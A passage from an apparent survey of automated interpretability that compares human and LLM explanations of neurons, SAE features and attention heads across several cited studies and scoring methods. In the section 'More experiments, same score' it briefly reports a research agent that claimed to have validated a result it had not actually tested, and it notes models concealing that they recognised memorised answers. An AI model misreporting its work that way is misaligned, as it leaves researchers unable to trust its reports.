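Kim and colleagues measured the labels with macro-F1. For one category, let $P$ be the share of features with that label that belong there, and $R$ the share of features belonging there that received the label. Then

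$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and macro-F1 is the average over the five categories. If an expert calls 20 features noisy, 15 of them correctly, and there are 25 noisy features in all, then $P$ is 0.75, $R$ is 0.6 and $F_1$ is about 0.67.

The labels the experts assigned by hand scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63, while those the classifier extended to other features scored only 0.29, 0.23 and 0.25. With both kinds of label combined, the experts' sessions scored between 0.37 and 0.41, hardly better than the 0.36 Kim and colleagues got by applying fixed thresholds to the automatic scores. Pooling all three experts' work raised the score to 0.62, mainly because every feature in the test then had a label from at least one person.

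The thresholds identified only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts identified 67 to 87% in their sessions. A stricter threshold might have caught more, but a pipeline that relied on these scores would have accepted many explanations of features with no coherent pattern. The thresholds did better on good explanations, recognising 84% of them compared with 55 to 75% for the experts.

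All these figures measure agreement with one of the researchers. The researcher and Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, and the researcher then chose each final label after consulting the model's reasons. Kim and colleagues say that the result reflects the researcher's interpretation and is not independent ground truth. The test was also hard for the classifier, because the system had deliberately given the experts ambiguous features to label. Only 27 of the 233 features belonged to the two "missed" categories, but those categories determine two fifths of the macro-F1, so a few debatable cases could shift it noticeably.

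Automated explanations can influence a person's judgement, as one expert's experience shows. This expert read a summary of the models' explanations before looking at the texts. For one feature, the summary was "missing", and the expert found few matches and rejected the explanations. The expert reversed the decision after noticing on a closer look that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The same happened with two more features. The other two experts read the texts first and had no such reversals.

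All three experts concluded that most failures came from the SAE and not from the explainers. In labelling by hand, they used "noisy activation" 61 times and the two "missed" categories 20 times. If they are right, a better explainer, human or automated, would fix only a minority of the bad explanations. This would also help explain why people and models score so similarly on SAE features. Something similar may be true of neurons, since Choi and colleagues found that their expert and their explainer tended to score low on the same ones.

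### Why the result changed after 2023

In 2023, people wrote better explanations than GPT-4. A year later, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, scored higher than an expert's. This improvement probably came more from changes in how researchers used the model than from a more capable explainer. Choi and colleagues call best-of-$k$ sampling their most effective way to improve descriptions, and they also fine-tuned the explainer and gave it a more readable prompt.

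The two comparisons also differed in several other ways, so it is impossible to say how much each difference mattered. OpenAI used contractors and GPT-2 XL, while Choi and colleagues used one selected expert and a newer Llama model, and scored the explanations differently. When Choi and colleagues used OpenAI's old format for showing activations, the explanations still scored above OpenAI's average, so something else in their set-up raised the scores. Paulo and colleagues found that simulation scores were higher when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the simulator than when Llama 70B was. The expert's score of 0.55 therefore cannot be used in place of the contractors' missing score.

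A fairer comparison would give people and automated methods the same units, the same evidence and either the same number of attempts or the same budget. The evaluation of MAIA, an automated agent that explains neurons in image models, is a partial precedent. According to Atkinson and Feucht, MAIA's developers gave people the same instructions and tools as the agent. On artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to those written by people.

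For language, OpenAI made 19 "neuron puzzles", which are invented activation patterns with a known correct explanation, and had one person solve them as a baseline. Researchers can check answers to such puzzles without a simulator, but real neurons are often messier, so a comparison of human and automated explanations would need both. For the real neurons, the comparison should use a scorer that neither the people nor the models have practised against, and test texts that include weak activations and near misses. Several people should write the explanations, because two experts could differ more from each other than an expert does from a model.

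Readers who don't know the source of each explanation could then judge the results, but this takes a lot of work. In their study of neurons in vision models, Oikarinen and colleagues settled on 180 inputs per neuron, each judged by three raters. For 100 neurons, that would mean 54,000 judgements for each set of explanations. They still expected an error of 20 to 25% in the estimated correlation for a neuron, about twice the relative gap between the expert and the explainer in Choi and colleagues' study. Detecting a difference that small would therefore require averaging over many neurons.

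The explainers in all these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. OpenAI found that more capable explainers scored higher, but the small difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B suggests that the gains can level off. If a unit has no coherent pattern, a stronger explainer may only be able to report that, which the usual scores would not reward.

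## Automated explanations of attention heads and how they compare with experts'

Nobody seems to have directly compared an expert's explanations of attention heads with a model's, as was done for Llama neurons. Researchers have instead treated published expert accounts, such as that of the indirect-object circuit, as correct and checked how closely a model's explanations of the same heads match them. They first had to find ways for a model to explain heads at all.

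### Heads explained through neurons

A head has no single activation by which to rank texts, so Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, measured how much a head contributes to one neuron's activation. This contribution is the product $h \cdot w$, where $h$ is the head's output and $w$ is the neuron's input weights. They chose next-token neurons, whose output vector closely matches the vector of one token in the vocabulary, so that a strong activation makes that token more likely. GPT-2 Large, for example, has such a neuron for "as".

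For each neuron, the researchers ran 10,000 texts through the model and kept the 20 on which the neuron was most active. They counted an attention head as active on a text if its contribution to the neuron was at least two standard deviations above the mean, and kept the heads that were active on between a quarter and three quarters of the 20 texts. One of these heads contributed to the "as" neuron after "as early" and "as high" but not after "such" or "so long". GPT-4 read the active and inactive texts and explained the head as responding to phrases about an approximate time, a range or a comparison.

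GPT-4 then received only the explanation and had to predict on which of ten new texts the head would be active. The score is

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP} + \frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right)$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of right and wrong "active" answers, and $TN$ and $FN$ the numbers of right and wrong "inactive" answers. If GPT-4 answers "active" five times and is right four times, and answers "inactive" five times and is right three times, the score is 0.7. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

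The mean score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, which is better than guessing. The distribution of scores differed significantly from a random baseline, but the typical explanation was not much use for prediction. Some explanations scored far higher, though with only ten test texts each, a few would do so by luck. The texts showed real differences between heads. For example, two heads contributed to the neuron for "number", one in rankings such as "peaked at number one" and the other in phrases such as "passport number".

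GPT-4 did worst on heads that responded to repetition. In one set of texts that activated a head, each text repeated a different phrase, such as "How many minutes are there". GPT-4 did not mention the repetition and wrote that the head was active in "a more complex context". These texts resemble those that induction heads respond to, so GPT-4 missed the best-known behaviour of attention heads.

Neo and colleagues also set heads to zero and found that the predicted token's probability fell more on texts where the head had been active. The drops were small, perhaps because other heads had the same effect. Even a good explanation of this kind covers only what a head contributes to one neuron, and the same head may contribute to thousands of others.

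### Sorting attention patterns by shape

In a later project, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring shapes in the attention patterns of every head instead of producing written explanations. They ran 256-token pieces of Java code through StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, and treated each attention pattern as a black-and-white picture. They trained a vision model to fill in pictures that were half hidden, then used its internal summaries of the patterns to group similar ones.

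The largest StarCoder2 model has 1,920 heads, and each head produced 110,000 patterns across 11 tasks, such as predicting a variable name or the end of a line. Some groups of patterns were familiar, including the diagonal stripes of induction heads. Others contained square blocks that the researchers had not seen described before. These blocks disappeared when the researchers fed the model random tokens, which suggests that the heads produce them when processing real code.

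The groups also carried some information about the model's errors. A classifier given only the group of each head's pattern distinguished right predictions from wrong ones with 55 to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the predictions were right. When Katzy and colleagues switched off a few of the heads that mattered most to the classifier, the largest model made up to 271 more correct predictions in 2,000 attempts to complete a line. When they switched off several hundred, it made no correct predictions.

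This approach covers every head, which no one has done by hand for a model of that size, but a person would still have to work out what each shape means. The researchers say that their method identifies patterns and does not explain them. They also grouped each head's patterns separately, so someone would have to name the shapes for each head instead of naming one short list for the whole model.

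### Programs that reproduce an attention pattern

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, by Hayes, Li and Andreas, covers every head with explanations that a person can read. The explainer, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a short Python function for each head that takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights. The function can use standard language-processing software, for instance to find the verb that a noun belongs to.

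The researchers recorded the head's attention on simple stories. They gave Claude a summary of the strongest attention weights in several sentences and asked for a function that would also work on new sentences. They ran the function, showed Claude the sentences on which it did best and worst, and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version fitted other sentences better as the head's program.

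The fit is the intersection over union (IoU) of the real table $A$ and the program's table $\hat{A}$:

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose that a head at one token divides its attention among three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program assigns them 1, 0 and 0. The smaller values in each pair add up to 0.7 and the larger values to 1.3, so the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

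IoU is a stricter measure than the share of attention that a program puts in the right place. The weights in each row of both tables add up to 1, so if that share is $m$, the IoU is $m/(2-m)$. A score of 0.69 therefore means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place.

The project covered 1,664 heads in four models: 144 each in GPT-2 small and BERT, 704 in TinyLlama and 672 in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers tried every program written for a model on every head of that model and kept the best fit for each head. These programs had an average IoU of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. The programs for BERT, whose heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, scored much lower.

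The paper reports these figures inconsistently. Its appendix gives averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. It also describes Llama's scores as moderate compared with GPT-2's, although Llama has the higher average in the main text. The abstract mentions fewer than 1,000 programs, while the main text counts one for each of the 1,664 heads. The programs clearly beat random and uniform attention in every model, but the averages are uncertain by several points.

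The best program for a head was rarely the one Claude had written for it. A program written for another head fit better for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. The programs Claude wrote for a particular head had an average fit of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. So Claude was not very good at working out a head's rule from its attention, but it was better at producing a large stock of plausible rules, some of which happened to suit many heads.

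A rule can describe a head well even if it was written for another, but that does suggest the winning rules are general. In GPT-2, many of them amount to "attend to the first token". Heads in many models put most of their weight on the first token of a text, a pattern known as an attention sink. If a head puts 80% of its attention there, a program with that single rule scores 67%, close to GPT-2's average. The program would not describe the remaining 20%, which may be the part that matters for the head's function. The researchers acknowledge that heads in this category can behave quite differently on other tokens.

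One of the paper's examples, L0H1 in GPT-2 small, shows how this could happen with another simple rule. In the sentence shown, nearly every token attends almost entirely to itself. But L0H1 is also one of the Duplicate Token Heads in the indirect-object circuit, which attend from the second "John" back to the first. A program that made every token attend to itself would fit the example very well but miss the behaviour the head is known for, and it would lose points only on sentences that repeat a word.

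### Replacing heads with their programs

Unlike an English sentence, a program can take a head's place inside the model. The researchers replaced the head's real attention pattern with the program's table and left the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ unchanged, so the head still copied information in its own way, but from the positions the program specified. They started with the heads whose programs fit best and worked down the list.

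They measured the damage by perplexity, which falls as a model gives more probability to the words that come next. The smallest average increase they report for replacing a quarter of the heads is 16%, equivalent to a rise from 10 to 11.6. Programs from the wrong category increased perplexity by over 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the heads at the top of the list are largely attention sinks, and a program that sends their attention elsewhere makes them write unwanted information into the residual stream.

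Deleting the heads is a better comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every stage. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been removed, after which the programs did better. The programs therefore preserve some of what the heads do, but many of the highest-scoring heads contributed little in the first place.

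The researchers also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found no significant loss with up to 30 or 40% of the heads replaced. These results do not support their conclusion that the programs can almost completely capture what those heads do, because deleting the heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's, were gone. If a model can answer the questions without a head, its answers can't show whether the explanation of that head is right. Each set also had only 200 questions, so a drop of a few percentage points would be hard to detect.

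### An agent and six published circuits

Unlike the work above, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares automated explanations of heads with those of experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues collected six circuits that researchers had already analysed and gave a model the same heads to explain.

| What the model has to predict | Subject model | Components | Groups in the expert account |
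|---|---|---|---|
| The indirect object ("Mary") | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| A later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| The last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| The colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| The contents of a box | Llama-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The explainer was an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, it received 20 prompts from the task, the token position to look at and some initial results. It could then ask for attention patterns, project the head's output onto the vocabulary, patch in the head's output from another prompt, and write its own prompts. After each round it had to list several hypotheses and propose experiments to choose between them. When it was satisfied, it wrote a description of one to three sentences. Claude then grouped the components by their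 descriptions, without further experiments.

Another model, GPT-5, judged which expert description for the same circuit best matched each of the agent's descriptions. The agent's description counted as correct if GPT-5 picked the description of the group to which the experts had assigned that component. Haklay and colleagues also compared the agent's groups with the experts' without using GPT-5.

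By these measures the agent was competitive with the experts, though it did not consistently reproduce their accounts. Its task was easier than the experts' because it was told which components mattered and at which token. The judging was also lenient, because GPT-5 chose from two to seven descriptions and the agent's version only had to be closer to the right one than to the others. For example, the circuit that predicts a later year has just two groups, one made up entirely of heads and the other entirely of MLPs.

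Such a comparison can miss differences like the one between the agent's and the experts' accounts of L9H9, one of the Name Movers. The agent concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name as the recipient. In the experts' account, L9H9 copies whichever name it attends to, and the S-Inhibition Heads in earlier layers keep it from attending to "John". The agent attributed to L9H9 a rule that several heads carry out together because it studied one component at a time and had no tool for tracing the effect of one head on another.

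The agent also concluded that L9H9 is specialised for human names and does not respond to companies or other things. It had tried only a few sentences about companies and generalised too far from them. L9H9 is also part of the acronym circuit, where, according to the expert account, it copies capital letters. GPT-5 could still easily match the agent's description to the Name Movers, because the description includes attending to the recipient's name and promoting it.

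### More experiments, same score

On average, the agent made 14.2 tool calls per component over 4.5 rounds. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a much simpler system, in which Claude Opus 4.1 received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote a description straight away. The simpler system did about as well as the agent, even though it could not follow up on odd results.

Parkhamchuk and Payne found a similar result for SAE features in *Automating interpretability with agents*. Over 27 features, their agent averaged 81.6% and EleutherAI's one-shot pipeline averaged 83.8%. Human experts who could test prompts and steer the model averaged 67.6%. The researchers suspect that the scoring penalised careful work. One expert's explanation, that a feature responded to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59% on detection, while the pipeline's explanation, "the phrase 'so far'",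 scored 97.5%.

Equal scores don't show that the agent's extra experiments were worthless. Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing final descriptions doesn't account for how a system arrived at them. Their agent tested whether a head's behaviour depended on the verb, the order of the names or the presence of a third person, but the scoring didn't reward these tests. Some of them could reveal that an expert's label was too broad, and the agent might lose points for reporting it.

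Conversely, a system can reach a plausible answer without doing the work. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a research agent that claimed to have validated its result on a task like the indirect-object one. The agent had only checked whether a component was on a list it had been given, without running the model.

### Doubts about the experts' labels

Some of the disagreements with experts arose because the experts' labels were wrong. An earlier study had called head L2H6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

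The label has some basis, since a head that ignored position would pick the previous token far less often in all but very short texts. The earlier researchers were also describing the head's behaviour in the indirect-object task, not in all text. But someone who read "previous-token head" in a list of explanations would expect much more than 42%, and an agent could lose points for describing the head more cautiously, even though its description was accurate.

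In the box task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with something like "Box F contains the". The expert account assigns 40 heads to a group called Value Fetchers, which are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested each of these heads on 500 prompts, and the results raised doubts about the whole group. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the right object in more than half of the prompts, and one did so in 2%. For five of the heads, the token their output favoured most was usually the name of a wrong object.

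A group of heads may still retrieve the right object if they make different mistakes that cancel out. A label for the group can then be accurate even if a description of a single head is not. An accurate group label is therefore not enough for full coverage, which requires an explanation that is true of each head.

Labels can also be out of date. The answer key for the Mary sentence still lists L10H7 as a Negative Name Mover, although McDougall and colleagues have since shown that its copy suppression is not limited to names. If the agent described copy suppression, the closest match would still be the old label, so it would get no more credit than for repeating that label. The key also omits eight of the circuit's 26 heads, the backup heads, which may well be harder to explain.

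### Memory and guesswork

The agent might also have memorised the answers during training. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the name of the indirect-object circuit and one example sentence, without access to the web or experiments, and asked it about the circuit. It correctly placed all 16 heads from five of the answer key's six groups, but wrongly added two heads to the Duplicate Token Heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, but misattributed the work to Anthropic.

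The agent's behaviour had not made this obvious. Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms, though the simpler system's description of L9H9 used the phrase "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes on a circuit that Claude could have recited, so an imperfect score doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the answers. *MechEvalAgent*, from the newsletter cichicago, gives the same reason for treating this circuit as one where a research agent is especially likely to invent its reasoning.

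Claude did not recognise the box task, but when asked how a model might solve it, Claude proposed that some heads link each object to its box, others find the box being asked about, and later heads attend to the object in that box and copy it. This is close enough to the published account to help with the matching. Most of the few circuits studied in detail involve finding an earlier token and copying it, so a well-informed guess will often be right.

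To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence on the indirect-object task. They replaced each result with a mixture,

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result},$$

where the shuffled result has the same numbers in a random order. If Claude had been reciting, its score should have stayed high even at $\alpha = 1$, where only shuffled results remain. Instead, the scores of both systems fell sharply once $\alpha$ passed 0.7.

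Below that level they hardly changed, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head's output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.7$, "Mary" still has at least 0.27, while some random token has about 0.63. The random token is different in every prompt, but a name from the sentence stands out each time, so a careful reader could recover the pattern. This would be easier for a model that had partly memorised the circuit. The experiment shows that Claude needed evidence, but it doesn't measure how much Claude's memory of the circuit helped it interpret that evidence.

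This problem will probably get worse, because newer models are trained on more interpretability papers, including those that criticise the old labels. A fair test needs circuits that nobody had published when the model was trained. Few such circuits have expert explanations, and each can be used only until its explanations appear online.

### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert. If two heads really do the same job, it should be possible to exchange them without changing what the model predicts. The test swaps the weights that determine where two heads attend ($W_Q$ and $W_K$), and separately those that determine what they copy ($W_V$ and $W_O$). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

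$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where each JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after one of the swaps. The researchers measured this for every pair of heads in a circuit, on 40 prompts.

They then checked whether heads that a system had put in the same group were closer to each other than to the rest. The measure is the silhouette score, which for a single head is

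$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

with $a$ the average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all the heads in each circuit. It omits the circuit for later years, where all the heads belong to one group.

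| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups did better than the agent's average in every circuit, and clearly better in three of the five. This is the best evidence so far that people still have an advantage in explaining heads, because it doesn't depend on anyone agreeing with their labels. The gap was largest for the boxes circuit, which has the most heads. But the systems' results varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. The test could be used to pick the most coherent grouping from many runs of a system, much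 as Choi and colleagues kept the best of 25 neuron explanations.

The experts' scores are low too. A score of 0.21 means heads in the same group are somewhat closer to each other than to the nearest other group, and 0.02 means they are hardly closer. Either some expert groups contain heads that aren't alike, or swapping heads is a poor measure of their similarity. The swaps may be at fault because heads in different layers can do the same job using information encoded in different forms, so exchanging their weights would break both. Also, where backup heads compensate, as they do for the Name Movers, a swap can destroy a head's function while barely changing the predictions.

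Haklay and colleagues support the measure by showing that groupings with higher silhouette scores tend to agree better with the experts' groupings. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three others, but only 0.03 for Pythia. This may be partly because four of Pythia's seven expert groups contain only one head, which has no other member to be close to. The argument is also slightly circular, since it relies on the same expert accounts that the measure was meant to replace.

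A more basic limit is that the test scores only how the heads are grouped, not how they are explained. If a system sorted the heads perfectly but swapped the descriptions of the Name Movers and the induction heads, its score would stay the same. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

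## Tests on new inputs and by intervention

Top-activating examples include no text on which the neuron is inactive and little on which it is weakly active, so an explanation can fit all of them and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron responds to sour foods, and its top examples mention lemons, limes and grapefruit. The explanation "fruit" fits all of them. To find the mistake, someone has to test a sentence about apples, where the neuron is inactive, or one about sauerkraut, where it is active but too weakly to appear among the top examples.

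Precision and recall measure these two errors separately. Let $E$ be the test texts that the explanation picks out, and $A$ the test texts on which the neuron is active. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Precision falls when the neuron is inactive on texts that match the explanation, and recall falls when it is active on texts that do not. Ten test sentences for the invented neuron mention, in order, a lemon, a lime, a grapefruit, sauerkraut, an apple, a pear, a banana, bread, a chair and a river. The neuron is active on the first four.

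| Explanation | Sentences it picks out | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lemons" | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "fruit" | 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "food" | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "sour foods" | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that checking an explanation only against top-activating examples measures recall, so "food" would be accepted as readily as "sour foods". They tested 18 scoring methods with two simple checks. Starting from a correct list of which inputs contain a concept, they either deleted half of the entries at random or added wrong ones, and looked at whether the score fell. F1 and correlation over all inputs passed both checks. Correlation over a mix of top-activating and random inputs, which is how Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's explanations, did not pass both.

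### GPT-4's most confident explanations

Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall for the explanations that had done best by OpenAI's own scoring. They drew 300 at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. (They count about 1,700 of these, more than the figure of just over 1,000 that OpenAI announced.)

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted an explanation and write a sentence around each one. They then checked whether the neuron was active on the word. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

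Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. So the neuron was inactive on about a third of the words that its explanation picked out, and the explanation missed half of the cases where the neuron was active. The explanations were still informative, since pairing an explanation with a random neuron gave an F1 of zero. Within this group, a higher simulation score did not indicate a better explanation. The correlation between the two was −0.1, but all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

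Some of the errors have a clear cause. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as "days of the week", but the neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended to be inactive on days that did not follow "on". Its activation seems to depend on the preposition, much as the "don't stop" neuron's activation depends on "don't". Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, was about as active on "drastic" and "enormous" as on "negligible" and "tiny". Huang and colleagues read 100 explanations with recall errors and found at least six where the neuron was active on the opposite of what the explanation described. More often, the words the explanation missed were unrelated to it but had something in common with each other, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

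The test is strict in counting any activation above zero, since GPT-4 had seen only excerpts where the neuron was highly active. Some of the missing recall may therefore come from weak activations that the explanation was never meant to cover. Weak activations don't explain the precision of 0.64, or why the neuron for minor changes activated just as strongly on the opposite words.

### Swapping activations

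Precision and recall concern only what activates a neuron. To test whether the model uses the neuron, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts in tasks whose answer depends on a concept such as numbers, verbs, places or people's names. About 27% of OpenAI's explanations mention one of the concepts they chose.

In one task, they copied the activations of a set of neurons from a prompt about another country into a run on "The capital of Canada is" and checked whether GPT-2 XL named the other country's capital instead of Ottawa. The score is the share of 256 such prompt pairs in which the answer changed as predicted.

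The experiment was designed to compare three ways of choosing which neurons to swap. In the first, the researchers ranked the neurons within a layer or a group of layers by how confidently GPT-4 had explained them as being about the concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to all of them. In the second, they picked neurons at random. In the third, they picked neurons whose activations were high on the concept's words and low on the other words in the test prompts.

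Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did no better than randomly chosen ones on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random but far worse than neurons chosen by activation. For deciding which neurons to edit, these explanations would therefore usually have been no more useful than random selection.

The comparison is a little unfair to the explanations, because the selection by activation used the test prompts, which GPT-4 had never seen. But that selection also shows that some neurons did carry the concept, although the explanations did not help to find them. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons by activation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the entire layer.

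However, a fifth of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer. Individual neurons may still carry information about the country. If hundreds of them do, the others still point to Canada after one has changed, just as the backup heads hid the effect of removing the Name Movers. But an explanation such as "names of countries" is not a reason to expect that editing that neuron will change the model's answers about countries.

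### Is English too vague?

Huang and colleagues also doubt that natural language is a good medium for explanations. One of GPT-4's explanations reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether question marks are included. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean the ingredients of pizza, all Italian food or both. Readers of the 300,000 stored explanations can't resolve these ambiguities by asking, as they could in conversation. Explainers could use a more exact kind of English, but readers would then need training to understand it, and the researchers think a programming language might work better.

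Vagueness cannot account for the error rates, though, because the test excluded ambiguous sentences. The explanation "days of the week", for example, is clear but describes its neuron incorrectly.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the doubt directly. They had GPT-4o-mini describe SAE features in a small formal language. A description can name an exact string (a "symbol"), a word in all its forms (a "lexeme") or a category (a "field"), and can combine these in sequence or limit them to a context. For example, a feature for politicians' surnames after their titles is described as the field "political title" followed by the field "last name".

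These descriptions were about as accurate as ones in ordinary English and shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two common ways of prompting for English. Boggust and colleagues tested statistically whether the formal descriptions were no worse than the English ones, and confirmed this for one measure on all three sets of features and for two other measures on one set each. They see the result as favouring the formal language, because its restrictions did not reduce accuracy. The result also suggests that ordinary English was not reducing accuracy much, because if loose wording were the main source of error, a stricter language should have scored clearly higher.

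The formal language doesn't remove vagueness either, because someone still has to decide whether "chair of the school board" belongs to the field "political title". A computer can run a program without anyone having to interpret it, so researchers could replace attention heads with programs and measure how much worse the model performed. But a program that recognises political titles would need a long list or another language model inside it. English will probably remain the practical choice for units that respond to topics. The debate's more useful lesson is that researchers should store some test sentences with each explanation, including a few on which the unit is inactive, to show readers what it does and doesn't respond to.

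### The same sentence in four versions

Most of these tests used only English text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, asked whether labels of SAE features still hold when the same content appears in another language or script. Serbian is convenient for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and a simple program can convert text between them without changing the words.

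The study used 300 sentences from news, children's books and travel guides, in English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of each, and native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected some. Karne ran the sentences and paraphrases through Google's Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features were active at the last token.

The labels came from Neuronpedia, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had written them. Karne kept the features that were active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase, and whose label described a topic or meaning. Such a feature ought to be active on the other versions too. The miss rate is the share of cases in which it was not. These are the figures for Claude's labels:

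| Version of the sentence | Miss rate, layer 16 | Miss rate, layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. The order of the rows matches how common each kind of text is on the web, where English makes up over 40% of pages and Serbian less than 0.3%. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text that the model saw most in training, but did not test this directly.

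Two choices in the study's design probably raise the miss rates for Serbian. The selection guaranteed that each feature worked on one English and one Russian version of the sentence, but not on a Serbian one, so Karne advises reading the gap between languages as an upper bound. The study also looked only at the last token, so it would count a feature as missing even if the feature had been active on "skier" earlier in the sentence. Neither choice explains the difference between the two Serbian scripts, because the study treated them alike.

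In the most informative part, Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The labels fitted the feature's top-activating examples at least partly in 92% of cases and fully in 83%, so they are good labels by the usual standard. But the sentence that the feature had missed contained the labelled concept at least partly in only 58% of cases.

The misses are therefore of two kinds. Where the concept was present, the label matched a sentence on which the feature was inactive, which is an error of precision. In the other 42%, the label correctly did not match the Serbian sentence. But the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions, which also lacked the concept, so the label did not cover everything that activates the feature. This is an error of recall and is unrelated to Serbian. One person judged all 60 cases and could see each one's layer and script, so the split could well be 50–50 or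 70–30.

### A bad label or a patchy feature

When a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fails to activate on a mention of an Olympic athlete, the fault seems to lie with the feature, and a better explainer might not have helped. In Karne's study, Claude's and Gemini's labels led to almost the same result. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones with Claude's labels and 1.36 times as often with Gemini's.

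Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two possibilities by leaving the label out. They gave 15 texts that activated a feature to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features of a Gemma model whose explanations had scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

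To check that the new texts themselves had not caused the failures, annotators compared some of the texts that had failed to activate the feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature.

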